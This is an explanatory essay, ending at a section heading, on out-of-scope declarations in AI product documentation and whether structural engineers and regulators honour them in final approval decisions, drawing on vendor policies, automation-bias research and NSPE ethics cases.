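# Out-of-scope declarations in AI product documentation, and whether users honour them in final approval decisions

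## What an out-of-scope declaration is and what final approval means

An out-of-scope declaration is a vendor's statement that a tool was not designed or tested for a particular use, or that users should not rely on it for that use. Vendors attach these declarations to many kinds of AI product. In engineering, the excluded uses tend to be high-stakes ones, such as approving a design, performing a safety function or judging whether something complies with a code. Final approval is the last decision that lets a design, product or action go ahead, and it is where the declaration matters most.

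A structural engineer finishing the drawings for a small office building might give an AI assistant the span, loads and steel section of one floor beam and ask whether the beam meets the building code. The vendor's documentation includes a statement that the assistant is not intended for this use. The assistant returns a short calculation ending in the word "compliant", and the engineer reads it, sees nothing odd and seals the drawing. In the United States, sealing is the act of a licensed professional in responsible charge, meaning one who has personally directed the work from start to finish.

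Four parties have made decisions by the time the steel arrives on site. The vendor decided what to build and test the assistant for, and what the documentation would say about other uses. The deployer, an engineering firm, decided to buy it, which tasks staff may use it for, and how many hours of checking the fee would cover. The signing engineer decided that the beam is adequate. The approving authority, the city's building department, decided that construction may start. The engineer's seal and the city's permit both count as final approvals, because the work cannot go ahead without both. The assistant made none of these decisions, but if the engineer did no other calculation and the building department did not redo the sums, its answer is the only reason anyone has to think the beam will hold.

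### Where the "out-of-scope" field came from

The term comes from machine-learning research. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model, giving its intended use and its test results broken down by group and condition. The "Intended Use" section would list the primary uses, the primary users and the "out-of-scope uses". They borrowed the last entry from warning labels on food and toys and disclaimers in electronics datasheets. In it, a developer would name technology that readers might confuse with the model, or related contexts where someone might try to use it, and point to a better-suited model if there was one. One of their sample entries is a warning against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Another is for an image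 classifier limited to black-and-white pictures, with a pointer to the colour version.

Those are limits on inputs. A vendor could write a similar limit for a beam checker ("steel sections only, no timber"), and an engineer could obey it without much thought.

One of the paper's two worked examples, a card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, contains a different sort of limit. The classifier scores how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic. Its intended uses include supporting human moderators, and the exclusions include "fully automated moderation". The card limits the role of the score, which may inform moderators but not replace them. Declarations against final approval have the same form. This kind of limit is much harder to obey or police because the software does exactly the same thing in the permitted use and the excluded one.

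Developers have since broadened what they list as out of scope. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports that open-source developers declare uses out of scope either because they did not design the model for the situation or because they think the stakes are too high for AI. Some entries rule out safety-critical systems. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, excludes "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", which restricts how the model is deployed rather than what it is used for. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) also covers potential misuse.

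Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy and usefulness depend on the integrity of whoever makes it. They left the study of how readers interpret and use the information to future work.

### Which document carries the declaration

The force of a declaration depends a good deal on where the vendor puts it.

| Document | What it covers | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Information, not an enforceable contract |
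| Transparency card | One AI feature inside a software product | Information for customers |
| Instructions for use | An AI system as supplied to a deployer | A legal duty on vendors of high-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Acceptable use policy | Uses that the vendor forbids | Binding, through terms of service or a licence |
| Licence | Permission to copy and run a model | Binding in form, though courts may not enforce its limits on use |

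*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which compares the policies of 30 developers, treats model cards as weaker than acceptable use policies. (Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many tasks.) A model card is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service seldom refer to it, so calling a use out of scope does not prohibit it. A user can lose their account for breaking an acceptable use policy, but not for ignoring a model card alone. One of Klyman's examples is Phi-2, a Microsoft language model. Its card puts direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation out of scope, but Microsoft distributes the model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use. A firm that adopted Phi-2 this way would go against the card without breaching the licence.

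Prohibition is stronger on paper, but it is unclear whether existing prohibitions cover the question about the beam. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Eight policies restrict medical advice, and five developers also restrict legal and financial advice, but engineering is not among Klyman's examples of highly regulated fields. Enforcement is weak too. Developers who let users download a model have few ways to see how it is used, and lawyers have not settled whether copyright covers such models, which puts the use restrictions in their licences in doubt. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can at least monitor prompts, but even if it read every one, it would see only a question about a beam and not whether the answer became an engineer's reason for applying a seal.

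Klyman expects companies to comply with such policies mostly because they fear legal trouble, and expects ordinary individuals to change their behaviour very little. An engineering firm is a company, but one of its engineers using a chatbot alone and under deadline may behave more like an individual. Klyman also sees these policies as a way to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user, which gives vendors a reason to write them whether or not anyone follows them.

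Transparency cards are closer to an engineer's work than model cards are, since engineers rarely ask a bare model about a beam and instead use a feature inside their design software. *AI Transparency Cards*, from the mapping-software company Esri, gives this as the reason for having them, explaining that model cards describe the model but leave out how the product uses it, for what purposes and with what safeguards. Autodesk, which makes AutoCAD and Revit, publishes similar cards. The guide to its *AI Transparency Cards* defines a limitation called "Not for safety-critical use", which means that nobody should rely on the feature or its outputs to fulfil a safety function. The guide also has a field for "Human oversight", where "Yes" means that users can review, edit or approve outputs before a final action. Esri's *AI Transparency Card Structure* contains nearly the same field. Both companies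 thereby record that the software allows a review, and Autodesk adds that users should carry one out, but a vendor's card cannot show whether they do.

The EU's version is the instructions for use. The AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the intended use an "intended purpose", and *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". In July 2026, an amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amending regulation, which the non-profit reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also says that a provider who clearly rules out conversion into a high-risk system doesn't have to help whoever converts it.

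The Act's definition of intended purpose, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers what a vendor says in promotional and sales material as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If a vendor writes "not for compliance decisions" in the manual and "instant code checking" in the advertisement, both statements count towards the tool's intended purpose.

### How advice and approval run together

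Advisory use means that the tool informs a person who also has other grounds for the decision. For example, an engineer who has already sized a beam by hand might ask the assistant whether any load case is missing. Final approval comes when an engineer seals the drawing.

Autodesk's Submittals Evaluation Agent is close to the boundary between advice and final approval. It checks submittals, the packages of product data and drawings that a contractor sends for approval before installing something. The agent compares a submittal with the project specification and produces a compliance report, so that the contractor can fix gaps early. The report is advisory because it comes before the formal review. But if the reviewer also sees a clean report, skims the submittal and stamps it, the report has in effect become the approval, even though every step happened in the right order.

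What went wrong there is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when an engineer skips a hand calculation because the assistant has already produced an answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which treats automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the assistant reports an undersized beam as compliant and the engineer seals the design. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the assistant never mentions lateral-torsional buckling, in which a beam twists sideways under load, so the engineer never checks for it. The distinction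 matters for approval because an omission error, unlike a commission error, leaves no false statement on the page for a careful reader to find.

Research on both errors goes back to aviation and other automated monitoring work. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports evidence of the bias with AI as well, including in medical diagnosis. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort may affect engineers too, since redoing a beam calculation takes extra work. But the result can't be assumed to transfer directly, because annotators have no professional licence at stake, and Bengio and colleagues note that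 the bias appears to vary with task, interface and accountability.

Scope creep is the gradual spread of a tool from its declared uses to others. For example, a firm buys an AI assistant to find clauses in the building code, and a year later its engineers are asking it whether beams comply. The person taking each step may not see it as a violation. EU law has a related category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Moving from looking up a rule to asking whether a design complies with it seems highly foreseeable.

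### What it would mean to honour a declaration

The question is whether the people who give final approval honour a vendor's statement that its tool is not for that purpose, and whether the statement protects anyone when they don't. The word "honour" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion.

On the strict reading, honouring the declaration means not using the assistant for the decision. The engineer may let it format the calculation sheet but must not use its verdict on the beam. On the looser reading, the engineer may ask for the verdict but must then check it independently. Vendors' wording can support either reading. "Not intended for compliance decisions" suggests the strict one, while "should not be relied on" allows the looser one.

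The looser reading hangs on the word "independently", and Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a reason to be strict about it. The paper is a theoretical model of AI in safety engineering, and it sorts ways of working by who sees what, and when. In what Siddique calls serial dependency, the AI produces an analysis and the human reads all of it before reviewing. Siddique argues that several things then narrow the review:

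- The AI's list frames what counts as a problem at all.
- Verifying the listed items crowds out the search for unlisted ones, because verification is bounded and shows visible progress.
- Reviewers doubt a concern of their own if the AI did not share it.
- Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes cut the time for analysis.

If the human and the AI instead work separately and someone compares the results afterwards, only the time pressure remains. If the human finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI to find gaps, the framing and the misdirected attention go away, though the self-doubt can come back during revision. Siddique also describes an arrangement that amounts to the strict reading, in which the AI does only auxiliary tasks such as formatting and cross-referencing. This works as long as those tasks stay separate from the core reasoning, and Siddique's model includes a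 probability that they won't.

In the beam example, the assistant reports that bending and shear are fine. An engineer who starts the review by reading that output will probably recheck bending and shear, find the arithmetic correct, and seal a beam that nobody has checked for buckling. An engineer who also reviews the output, but writes down the necessary checks before opening the assistant, would notice that the buckling check was missing.

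The size of the effect is still a guess. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on verification and the rest on independent exploration. The model also concerns hazard analysis, where experts legitimately disagree and no complete list of hazards exists. A code check on a single beam is a more bounded task, so the narrowing may well be weaker there. Even if it is, reading an answer and finding it plausible is a different check from working the problem before seeing the answer.

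People who agree on these definitions still disagree about how useful the declarations are. Some hold that the signing engineer's duty is enough, because the engineer must verify the design whatever tool produced it, and the declaration is only a reminder. Others hold that people will predictably rely on a quick tool that is usually right, and that a warning in the documentation will not stop them. A third group would accept a tool's output for approval only after tool qualification, a formal process showing that engineers can trust the tool for a stated task without a full recheck.

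## How vendors word the exclusion of approval, safety and compliance decisions

People who argue about whether declarations protect anyone often have different sentences in mind. A vendor who wants to keep the beam assistant out of the decision to seal a drawing could write any of these:

- "The assistant cannot check a beam against the code." This describes the software. It is either true or false, and the next update can change which.
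- "We have not tested the assistant on code checks." This describes the vendor's evidence. For all anyone knows, the assistant is excellent at them.
- "Do not rely on the assistant for code checks." This is advice.
- "You may not use the assistant for code checks." This is a contract term.

Wording with less legal force can be more useful. When a vendor writes that its tool "cannot" make approval, safety or compliance decisions, nobody is bound by it, but an engineer who believes it has a good reason to stop asking the tool for them. If the vendor instead writes that users "may not" use the tool for these decisions, an engineer who does so can lose their account without learning what the tool gets wrong.

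### What the tool cannot do

Graitec's *AI Transparency Card* for the 2027 version of Advance Design, a structural analysis program, describes the program's built-in chat assistant. The card lists 39 functions that the assistant can call. Fourteen only read the model or its results, and the other 25 write to the model, creating materials, beams, slabs, supports, piles and loads. The card also lists thirteen things the AI cannot do. One is "No design checks", which Graitec explains as no verification against codes such as Eurocode (the European design rules) or ACI (the American concrete rules). Graitec later adds that the AI "does not validate structural adequacy, code compliance, or constructability".

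Graitec's statement about compliance is very clear, but it covers less than it seems to. Although the assistant has no function for running a code check, it is still a language model, and users can ask it "is this beam OK?" It can look up the beam's section, material and bending moments, which are much of what a hand check needs. Graitec doesn't state that the assistant will decline to answer.

The larger gap is that the assistant can build the model that somebody later checks. For a beam of span L under a uniform load w, the largest bending moment is wL²/8, at midspan, if the ends are free to rotate, and wL²/12, at the supports, if they are fixed. If the assistant creates fixed supports where the real connections will let the beam rotate, the calculated maximum is a third too low. The engineer then runs the program's ordinary code check, and an undersized beam may pass. Graitec's statement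 remains true because the AI played no part in that check.

Graitec asks users to verify everything the AI creates, "visually and numerically", before analysis or design. The assistant gives engineers little help with this. According to Graitec's own list, it cannot check a model for completeness or consistency, and it cannot delete or modify elements it has created.

Bentley Systems, which makes the structural program STAAD, presents code checking as a feature. *From Code to Command*, an article by Macdonald and Kellner on Bentley's site, describes a demonstration in which the AI assistant Claude operated STAAD, optimised a steel structure step by step and checked each version against local building codes. The contrast with Graitec is smaller than it looks, because STAAD does the checking and Claude only operates it. But an error in the loads or supports would persist through every round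 of optimisation. The article also reports that Bentley's engineers used AI agents to cut the weight of a steel structure by 40 per cent. Some of that weight may have been spare capacity that would have absorbed a modelling mistake.

"Cannot" statements also go out of date. Autodesk tells users of InfoWater Pro, its software for modelling water networks, that the current AI capabilities "do not include any editing of your data". The next sentence describes how the assistant will behave once it can edit data. An engineer who learned the limit this year could be wrong about it next year without having been careless.

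### Untested uses and advice against reliance

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing under an international reporting framework, describes three classes of use. "Restricted uses" are subject to specific limits, typically on how Microsoft's technology is developed or deployed. "Sensitive uses" could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and they require notice to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and extra governance steps. "Unsupported uses" are foreseeable uses "for which the AI system was not designed or evaluated", or uses that Microsoft advises customers to avoid.

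The "unsupported" class is the closest to an out-of-scope declaration. Its definition joins "not tested" and "do not rely" with an "or", so a customer can't tell whether Microsoft tried an unsupported use and disliked the results or never tried it. This matters to an engineering firm, which could run its own trials of an untested use but would probably waste money on them if the vendor already knows that the tool does badly.

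Microsoft mostly uses the word "avoid" in its note on Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software). It tells customers to avoid scenarios in which the system could cause someone significant physical or psychological injury. Read literally, that covers structural design, since a structural failure can injure people. But the examples are diagnosing patients and prescribing drugs, so an engineer skimming for a mention of engineering would not find one there. Microsoft leaves it to the customer's organisation to evaluate the safety implications and legal duties of a particular use. Its manufacturing example of an intended use keeps "final decision-making authority" with management, but those decisions are about stock levels and shift rosters.

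The same note contains an actual "not tested" statement, though not where an engineer might expect it. Microsoft did not create, test or verify any third-party system that a customer connects to an agent. That would include a firm's own analysis program if the firm connected it to an agent.

The vaguest wording is in the note on Copilot for individuals, the chatbot an engineer might use from a personal account. Microsoft (2026) encourages users to review all content before making decisions because AI "may not be suitable for certain use cases", but does not identify those cases. Elsewhere in the note, Microsoft mentions that Copilot can run code to complete complex calculations, which an engineer could easily take as encouragement to use it for checking a beam.

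Autodesk's label "Not for safety-critical use" is also advice against reliance. It depends on the term "safety function", which Autodesk does not define in its guide to the cards. In machinery and process engineering, a safety function is typically active, such as an emergency stop that halts a press. A floor beam has no safety function in that sense, so the label would not cover the beam question. In ordinary English, though, holding up a floor full of people is safety-critical, so a controls engineer and a structural engineer could disagree about whether the label applies.

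The other three limitations in the guide are that some actions are irreversible, results may vary with the inputs, and results may be inconsistent. None of the four limitations is about compliance or approval. Autodesk attaches these labels feature by feature, so the safety warning covers only the features whose cards carry it. The guide's general advice to review outputs matters most for features whose "Human oversight" field reads "No", because they apply their output automatically, with no required review step.

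### Prohibitions that a human review lifts

General-purpose AI providers do use the words "may not". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers actions that materially affect a person's safety, among other interests, in areas such as critical infrastructure and product safety components. A November 2025 copy of the policies has "decisions" instead of "actions". The current text specifies that actions include decisions, transactions and submissions, so it would more clearly cover an agent that filed a permit application by itself than the earlier wording did.

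OpenAI's rule might not stop the engineer with the beam. Its list of areas is open-ended, so it could cover an office floor because of the floor's effect on safety, although OpenAI doesn't mention building design. But the rule applies only to decisions made "without human review", and OpenAI doesn't define a review. The engineer's glance at the answer before sealing the drawing arguably satisfies the policy in full, even with the buckling check missing. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent require even less, ruling out automated decisions about critical infrastructure and safety components "without human involvement".

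OpenAI has narrowed its separate rule on licensed advice. After the October 2025 revision, the law firm Baker Donelson quoted the rule as prohibiting the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The current rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. A start-up that sold homeowners an automatic beam checker with no engineer involved might well break the rule. A licensed engineer asking about a beam on their own project would not, because they are the licensed professional and aren't offering a tool to anyone.

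OpenAI used to control applications more directly. According to its changelog, until October 2022 developers needed its approval for an application, and until November 2022 they had to register applications. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the most careful definition of a review. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The policy defines this person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer stays responsible for the result.

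That is close to a description of a signing engineer, but the rule does not apply to engineering design. Anthropic limits it to eleven areas:

- legal advice
- medical advice
- finance
- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to healthcare
- public benefits
- legal status and adjudication

It also exempts business operations "that do not advise or decide about a specific individual". The requirements protect people who are the subject of a decision, such as a loan applicant or a patient. A faulty beam endangers whoever is under it, and nobody can identify that person in advance.

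In 2025, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing model outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation, including businesses, but the recommendation must still concern an individual in one of the eleven areas.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also announced controls for physical actions, and these do apply to engineering. They cover hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example in a hoist, a pressure system or an industrial process. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits on things like speed, force and temperature, whatever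 the model outputs.

I would rather have that last control than any number of warnings, since it works even if nobody reads the policy again after installation.

 

Anthropic exempts plans, code and toolpaths (the routes a cutting machine follows) that a qualified person reviews before the equipment runs them. The exemption does not include the word "meaningfully", so a quick review might satisfy it.

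Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights if they are made "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Its seven example domains run from employment to social welfare and do not include engineering. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which govern developers' access to its Gemini models, forbid use in clinical practice even with human review, and a later version keeps this ban. The 2024 terms also tell developers not to rely on the services for "medical, legal, financial, or other professional advice", which presumably includes engineering advice.

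So a vendor can write an unconditional ban when it wants one. Google's ban also covers any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator, which suggests that Google wants to keep its model out of that process. Such regulators approve products, and their review of a device could extend to a general-purpose model inside it, whereas a building department approves drawings and has no reason to ask Google for anything.

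### Which uses each vendor excludes

No vendor in this table excludes final approval, safety and compliance decisions all by name.

| Vendor and document | Final approval | Safety | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graitec, assistant card | Not named | Cannot: does not validate structural adequacy | Cannot: no code-based design checks |
| Autodesk, guide to cards | Not named | Do not rely, for features that carry the label | Not named |
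| Microsoft, agent service note | Not named as an exclusion | Do not rely ("avoid") where serious injury could result | Not named; the customer must assess its legal duties |
| OpenAI, usage policies | May not automate high-stakes steps without human review | The same rule, with infrastructure and product safety components as examples | Not named; may not offer others tools for licensed advice without a professional |
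| Anthropic, usage policy | May not act without qualified review in eleven areas, none of them engineering design | May not let the model drive dangerous hardware without a human stop and independent limits | No rule for engineering codes |
| Google, use policy and API terms | May not automate decisions that harm individual rights without supervision | May not use in clinical practice | Do not rely for professional advice (2024 terms) |

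The table does not include the statement "not tested". A firm hoping to qualify a tool for a task would want this statement most, because it would show the limits of the vendor's evidence.

Engineering vendors often take another approach to final approval and state who makes the decision. Autodesk's submittals agent produces what Autodesk calls an "advisory compliance report". Datagrid's *Summary Spec Submittal Agent* does much the same job, but Datagrid advertises that it compares submittals with the specification "to determine compliance". On another page, Datagrid says that licensed professionals and project managers "retain full review authority and approval judgment". Autodesk similarly describes its assistant in InfoWater Pro as "designed to support you, not replace your decision-making".

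These statements don't limit what anyone uses the tool for. An engineer who stamps a submittal after glancing at the agent's report has retained full authority without exercising it. Autodesk goes further in its summary of an agent that extracts prices from subcontractors' bids, where it states as fact that the estimator "reviews every value against the source document" before anything is saved. Those estimators don't work for Autodesk, and even software that requires a click before saving can't ensure that they have read the document.

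### Autodesk's marketing beside its cards

Autodesk writes that its transparency cards function "like nutrition labels for AI".

In a guide for subcontractors, Autodesk advertises that its Assistant "quickly finds, validates, and summarizes critical information from massive specification documents". The guide lists compliance standards among the details that subcontractors must not lose track of. According to its card, the Assistant works out what a user wants, then draws on features of the software, specialised agents and other services to answer the question or do the job. Finding and summarising fit that description well enough, but it does not mention validating. The guide to the cards leaves that job to users, who are asked to review outputs for "accuracy, completeness, and suitability for their intended use". A subcontractor who had read only the advertisement could reasonably think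 that the Assistant had already done the validation.

The gap on safety is narrower. On a page about construction AI, Autodesk credits such software with "helping improve productivity, quality, and safety" and lists risk detection among the capabilities of its own product, Forma. This is compatible with a label telling people not to rely on a feature for a safety function, because a tool that points out extra hazards improves safety as long as people keep looking for those it misses. The page also includes the caveat that the goal is to augment human expertise, not replace it.

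Macdonald and Kellner quote a Bentley manager, Biswatosh Purkayastha, promising "precise, trustworthy automation that you can rely on". In the same article, Bentley's chief technology officer, Julien Moutte, warns that AI with 90 per cent accuracy leaves the engineer with 100 per cent of the liability. The most useful caution comes from a guest speaker, the structural engineer Timo Harboe Zollner, who spent six hours debugging an AI-written script for STAAD and would never use one on a real project without understanding every line.

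### How common the statements are

Two studies have counted declarations or related documents among openly available models. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* began with 2,347 documents. Of these, 1,869 were cards for models among the 2,000 most downloaded in December 2023 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The other 478 came from repositories with at least ten stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The researchers searched for ethics-related keywords, grouped near-identical passages so that copied text would not dominate, and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 265 documents.

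*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* reports 87 instances of out-of-scope uses, found in about 27 per cent of the documents in this set. Of these, 46 (about 52.9 per cent) concern critical tasks, a broad category that includes generating factually correct content and making critical judgements about people. For example, the card for a personality classifier rules out decisions on employment or education. Only some of the 46 mention safety-critical systems. Another 31 per cent of the instances concern deployment. The card for NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, describes it as a research model that is "not released for production deployment".

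The share among all model cards is probably lower than 27 per cent, because every document in the set had already passed a keyword filter for ethical content, though a card with none of the keywords could still list an excluded use.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a model card of some kind for 498 models, an explicit licence for 425, safety-specific fields for 376 and an acceptable use policy for 106. Nearly every popular model therefore has a place for a declaration, but only about a fifth come with a policy that forbids anything. The count excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so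 the figure depends quite heavily on this exclusion. I think the exclusion is right, because a downloader who reads the card and the licence would never learn that the policy exists.

 

Chae and colleagues found that safety sections in model cards often give only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without describing tests or observed failures that an engineer could use. When they searched the cards for safety keywords, the most common terms concerned information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards (256), and harmful bias (183). The number of governance-related keywords varied much more by developer than by model popularity. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation, while Meta and Google used more of these keywords than most developers.

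Both studies cover models that anyone can download, not features inside commercial engineering software such as Graitec's or Autodesk's, so there is no comparable figure for those products. If engineering vendors are like model developers, and documentation depends on the habits of whoever writes it, an engineer who changes software can't assume that a missing warning means a safer tool, because the new vendor may just write shorter cards.

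## The view that the signing engineer's duty is enough

If this view is right, the gaps in vendors' wording do little harm, because a licensed engineer has to verify the beam whatever is written on the vendor's card. A competent engineer can see from the declaration what the tool doesn't cover and do that work themselves. Vendors have an interest in this arrangement, but professional bodies and licensing boards also defend it, for their own reasons.

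### What the vendor cannot know

The assistant left out the buckling check. Whether a floor beam can buckle sideways depends on what holds its top flange in place. A concrete slab fixed along the flange is usually enough, but during construction the slab may not be there yet. The vendor can't know whether it is, while the engineer can look at another drawing or call the contractor. The engineer can also find out whether the tenant plans to fill the floor with filing cabinets and whether the city has amended the code, which the vendor can't know either. Testing the product wouldn't let a vendor promise that "compliant" is the right answer for this beam, so a vendor is being accurate when it declares that decision out of scope.

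Technology vendors interviewed for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade association, also argued that AI often gives false answers because it lacks engineering context, and that the underlying technology is not fundamentally unreliable. Vendors have a commercial interest in this view, but the buckling example suggests it is at least partly true.

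The decision requires knowledge of the tool as well as the project, and the vendor is better placed to know the tool. The engineer sees one answer, but the vendor can run the assistant on thousands of beams and count how often it fails to account for buckling.

PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, has tried to deal with this in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). Before using a tool, engineers are to review its documentation, intended use and validation, and assess whether it suits the task. They must also test it on problems with known answers and look for the conditions in which it fails. PEGNL accepts that nobody outside the developer can fully inspect a large language model. For tools built on one, it expects engineers to pick a reputable provider that documents its limitations, show that they considered those limitations, and add more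 human review to make up for what they can't inspect.

This requirement gives a declaration some of the force a model card lacks by itself. An engineer in Newfoundland who asks an assistant for a code check without opening its documentation has skipped a step the regulator requires, and PEGNL warns that ignoring its guidelines could lead to discipline. But the requirement does not ban use outside the declared scope. An engineer who read the card, tried the assistant on fifty beams with known solutions and then checked the real beam by hand would seem to comply.

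Other regulators ask for less. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Licensees should review its outputs and stay within their competence, and the board decided its existing rules already cover the matter. The opinion does not mention the vendor's documentation. NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that asks licensees to understand AI's limitations and perform independent checks. Each state decides whether to make it binding. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes the statement on to licensees with a letter explaining that Idaho has not adopted it into law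 or rule.

### The name and the penalty

A seal identifies one person, who can lose the right to practise, whereas a phrase like "human review" leaves that person unspecified. PEGNL also does not allow engineers to blame software for a result or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

Florida's licensing board publishes figures that indicate how likely a penalty is, in the same newsletter as Raybon's *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025). In the year to June 2025, the board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and found 96 of them legally sufficient. It filed 30 formal charges and issued 17 final orders. It suspended two engineers' licences and revoked none. The board renewed 41,603 licences that year, or roughly 2,400 for every final order.

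A low rate of discipline could mean that the threat works, since a perfect deterrent would produce no cases. Engineers also worry about lawsuits, which these figures don't include. But discipline generally starts with a complaint, and nobody complains about an undersized beam that is still standing. Office floors seldom carry their full design load, so the beam could stand for decades. An engineer deciding whether to spend another twenty minutes on it therefore faces a severe but very unlikely penalty.

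### Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases. The opinions are guidance and carry no penalty. One opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), applies the professional duty to AI in detail.

Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing. Client W wants a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A has monitored for over a year. The client also wants plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A used to rely on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts, but Engineer B has retired. Engineer A turns to AI for both jobs, using drafting software that is new to the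 market and that Engineer A has never tried.

Engineer A checks the AI's draft of the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and running phrases through a search engine to check for copied text. Engineer A gives the plans a cursory review and makes a few adjustments for site conditions. Engineer A does not tell the client about using AI for either document.

Client W finds the report satisfactory but remarks that it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require, so Client W sends them back.

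The board reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and verified the text, but uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.
- Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans was.
- Engineer A had no duty to disclose the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

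The third conclusion fits awkwardly with the board's own discussion, which held that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure.

The case partly supports the view that the engineer's duty is enough. The board found Engineer A at fault without asking what the vendor had declared about the drafting tool, and nothing in the documentation would have changed that finding. But the duty only determined who was to blame. Engineer A was licensed, experienced and responsible, and still missed the safety features, the same kind of omission error as in the beam example. The client caught it, but a client with less technical knowledge might have built from the plans.

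### Where the reasoning came from

The board had considered a version of this argument decades earlier. In NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, Case 90-6, it decided that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they had done the work themselves or directed others. It also warned that engineers might use such a system as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", and might be tempted to adopt a solution without fully understanding it because the system had given good results before.

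To reach that answer, the board had to soften an older ruling. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because there were too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that nobody practised that way. In Case 90-6, the board agreed that its code must not impose an "impossible or idealistic standard", and allowed engineers to seal plans they had "checked and reviewed" in some detail.

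In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), a chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities receives an advertisement promising that a CD-ROM will make design as easy as pointing and clicking, "no matter your design experience". The engineer orders it and starts offering design and construction services. The board compared this to buying a certificate from a diploma mill and said the engineer was in effect "self-certifying" competence. The advertisement was the opposite of an out-of-scope declaration, but it did not change the engineer's duty.

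Case 24-2 combines Case 90-6, which allows the tool if the engineer reviews its work, with Case 98-3, which forbids using it in place of judgement. The board distinguished Engineer A from the chemical engineer in Case 98-3, because Engineer A knew the field but was working without the colleague who used to catch mistakes. That is more worrying than the CD-ROM case, because licensing boards can screen for incompetence far more easily than for a competent engineer who has lost a reviewer.

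### What firms and structural engineers advise

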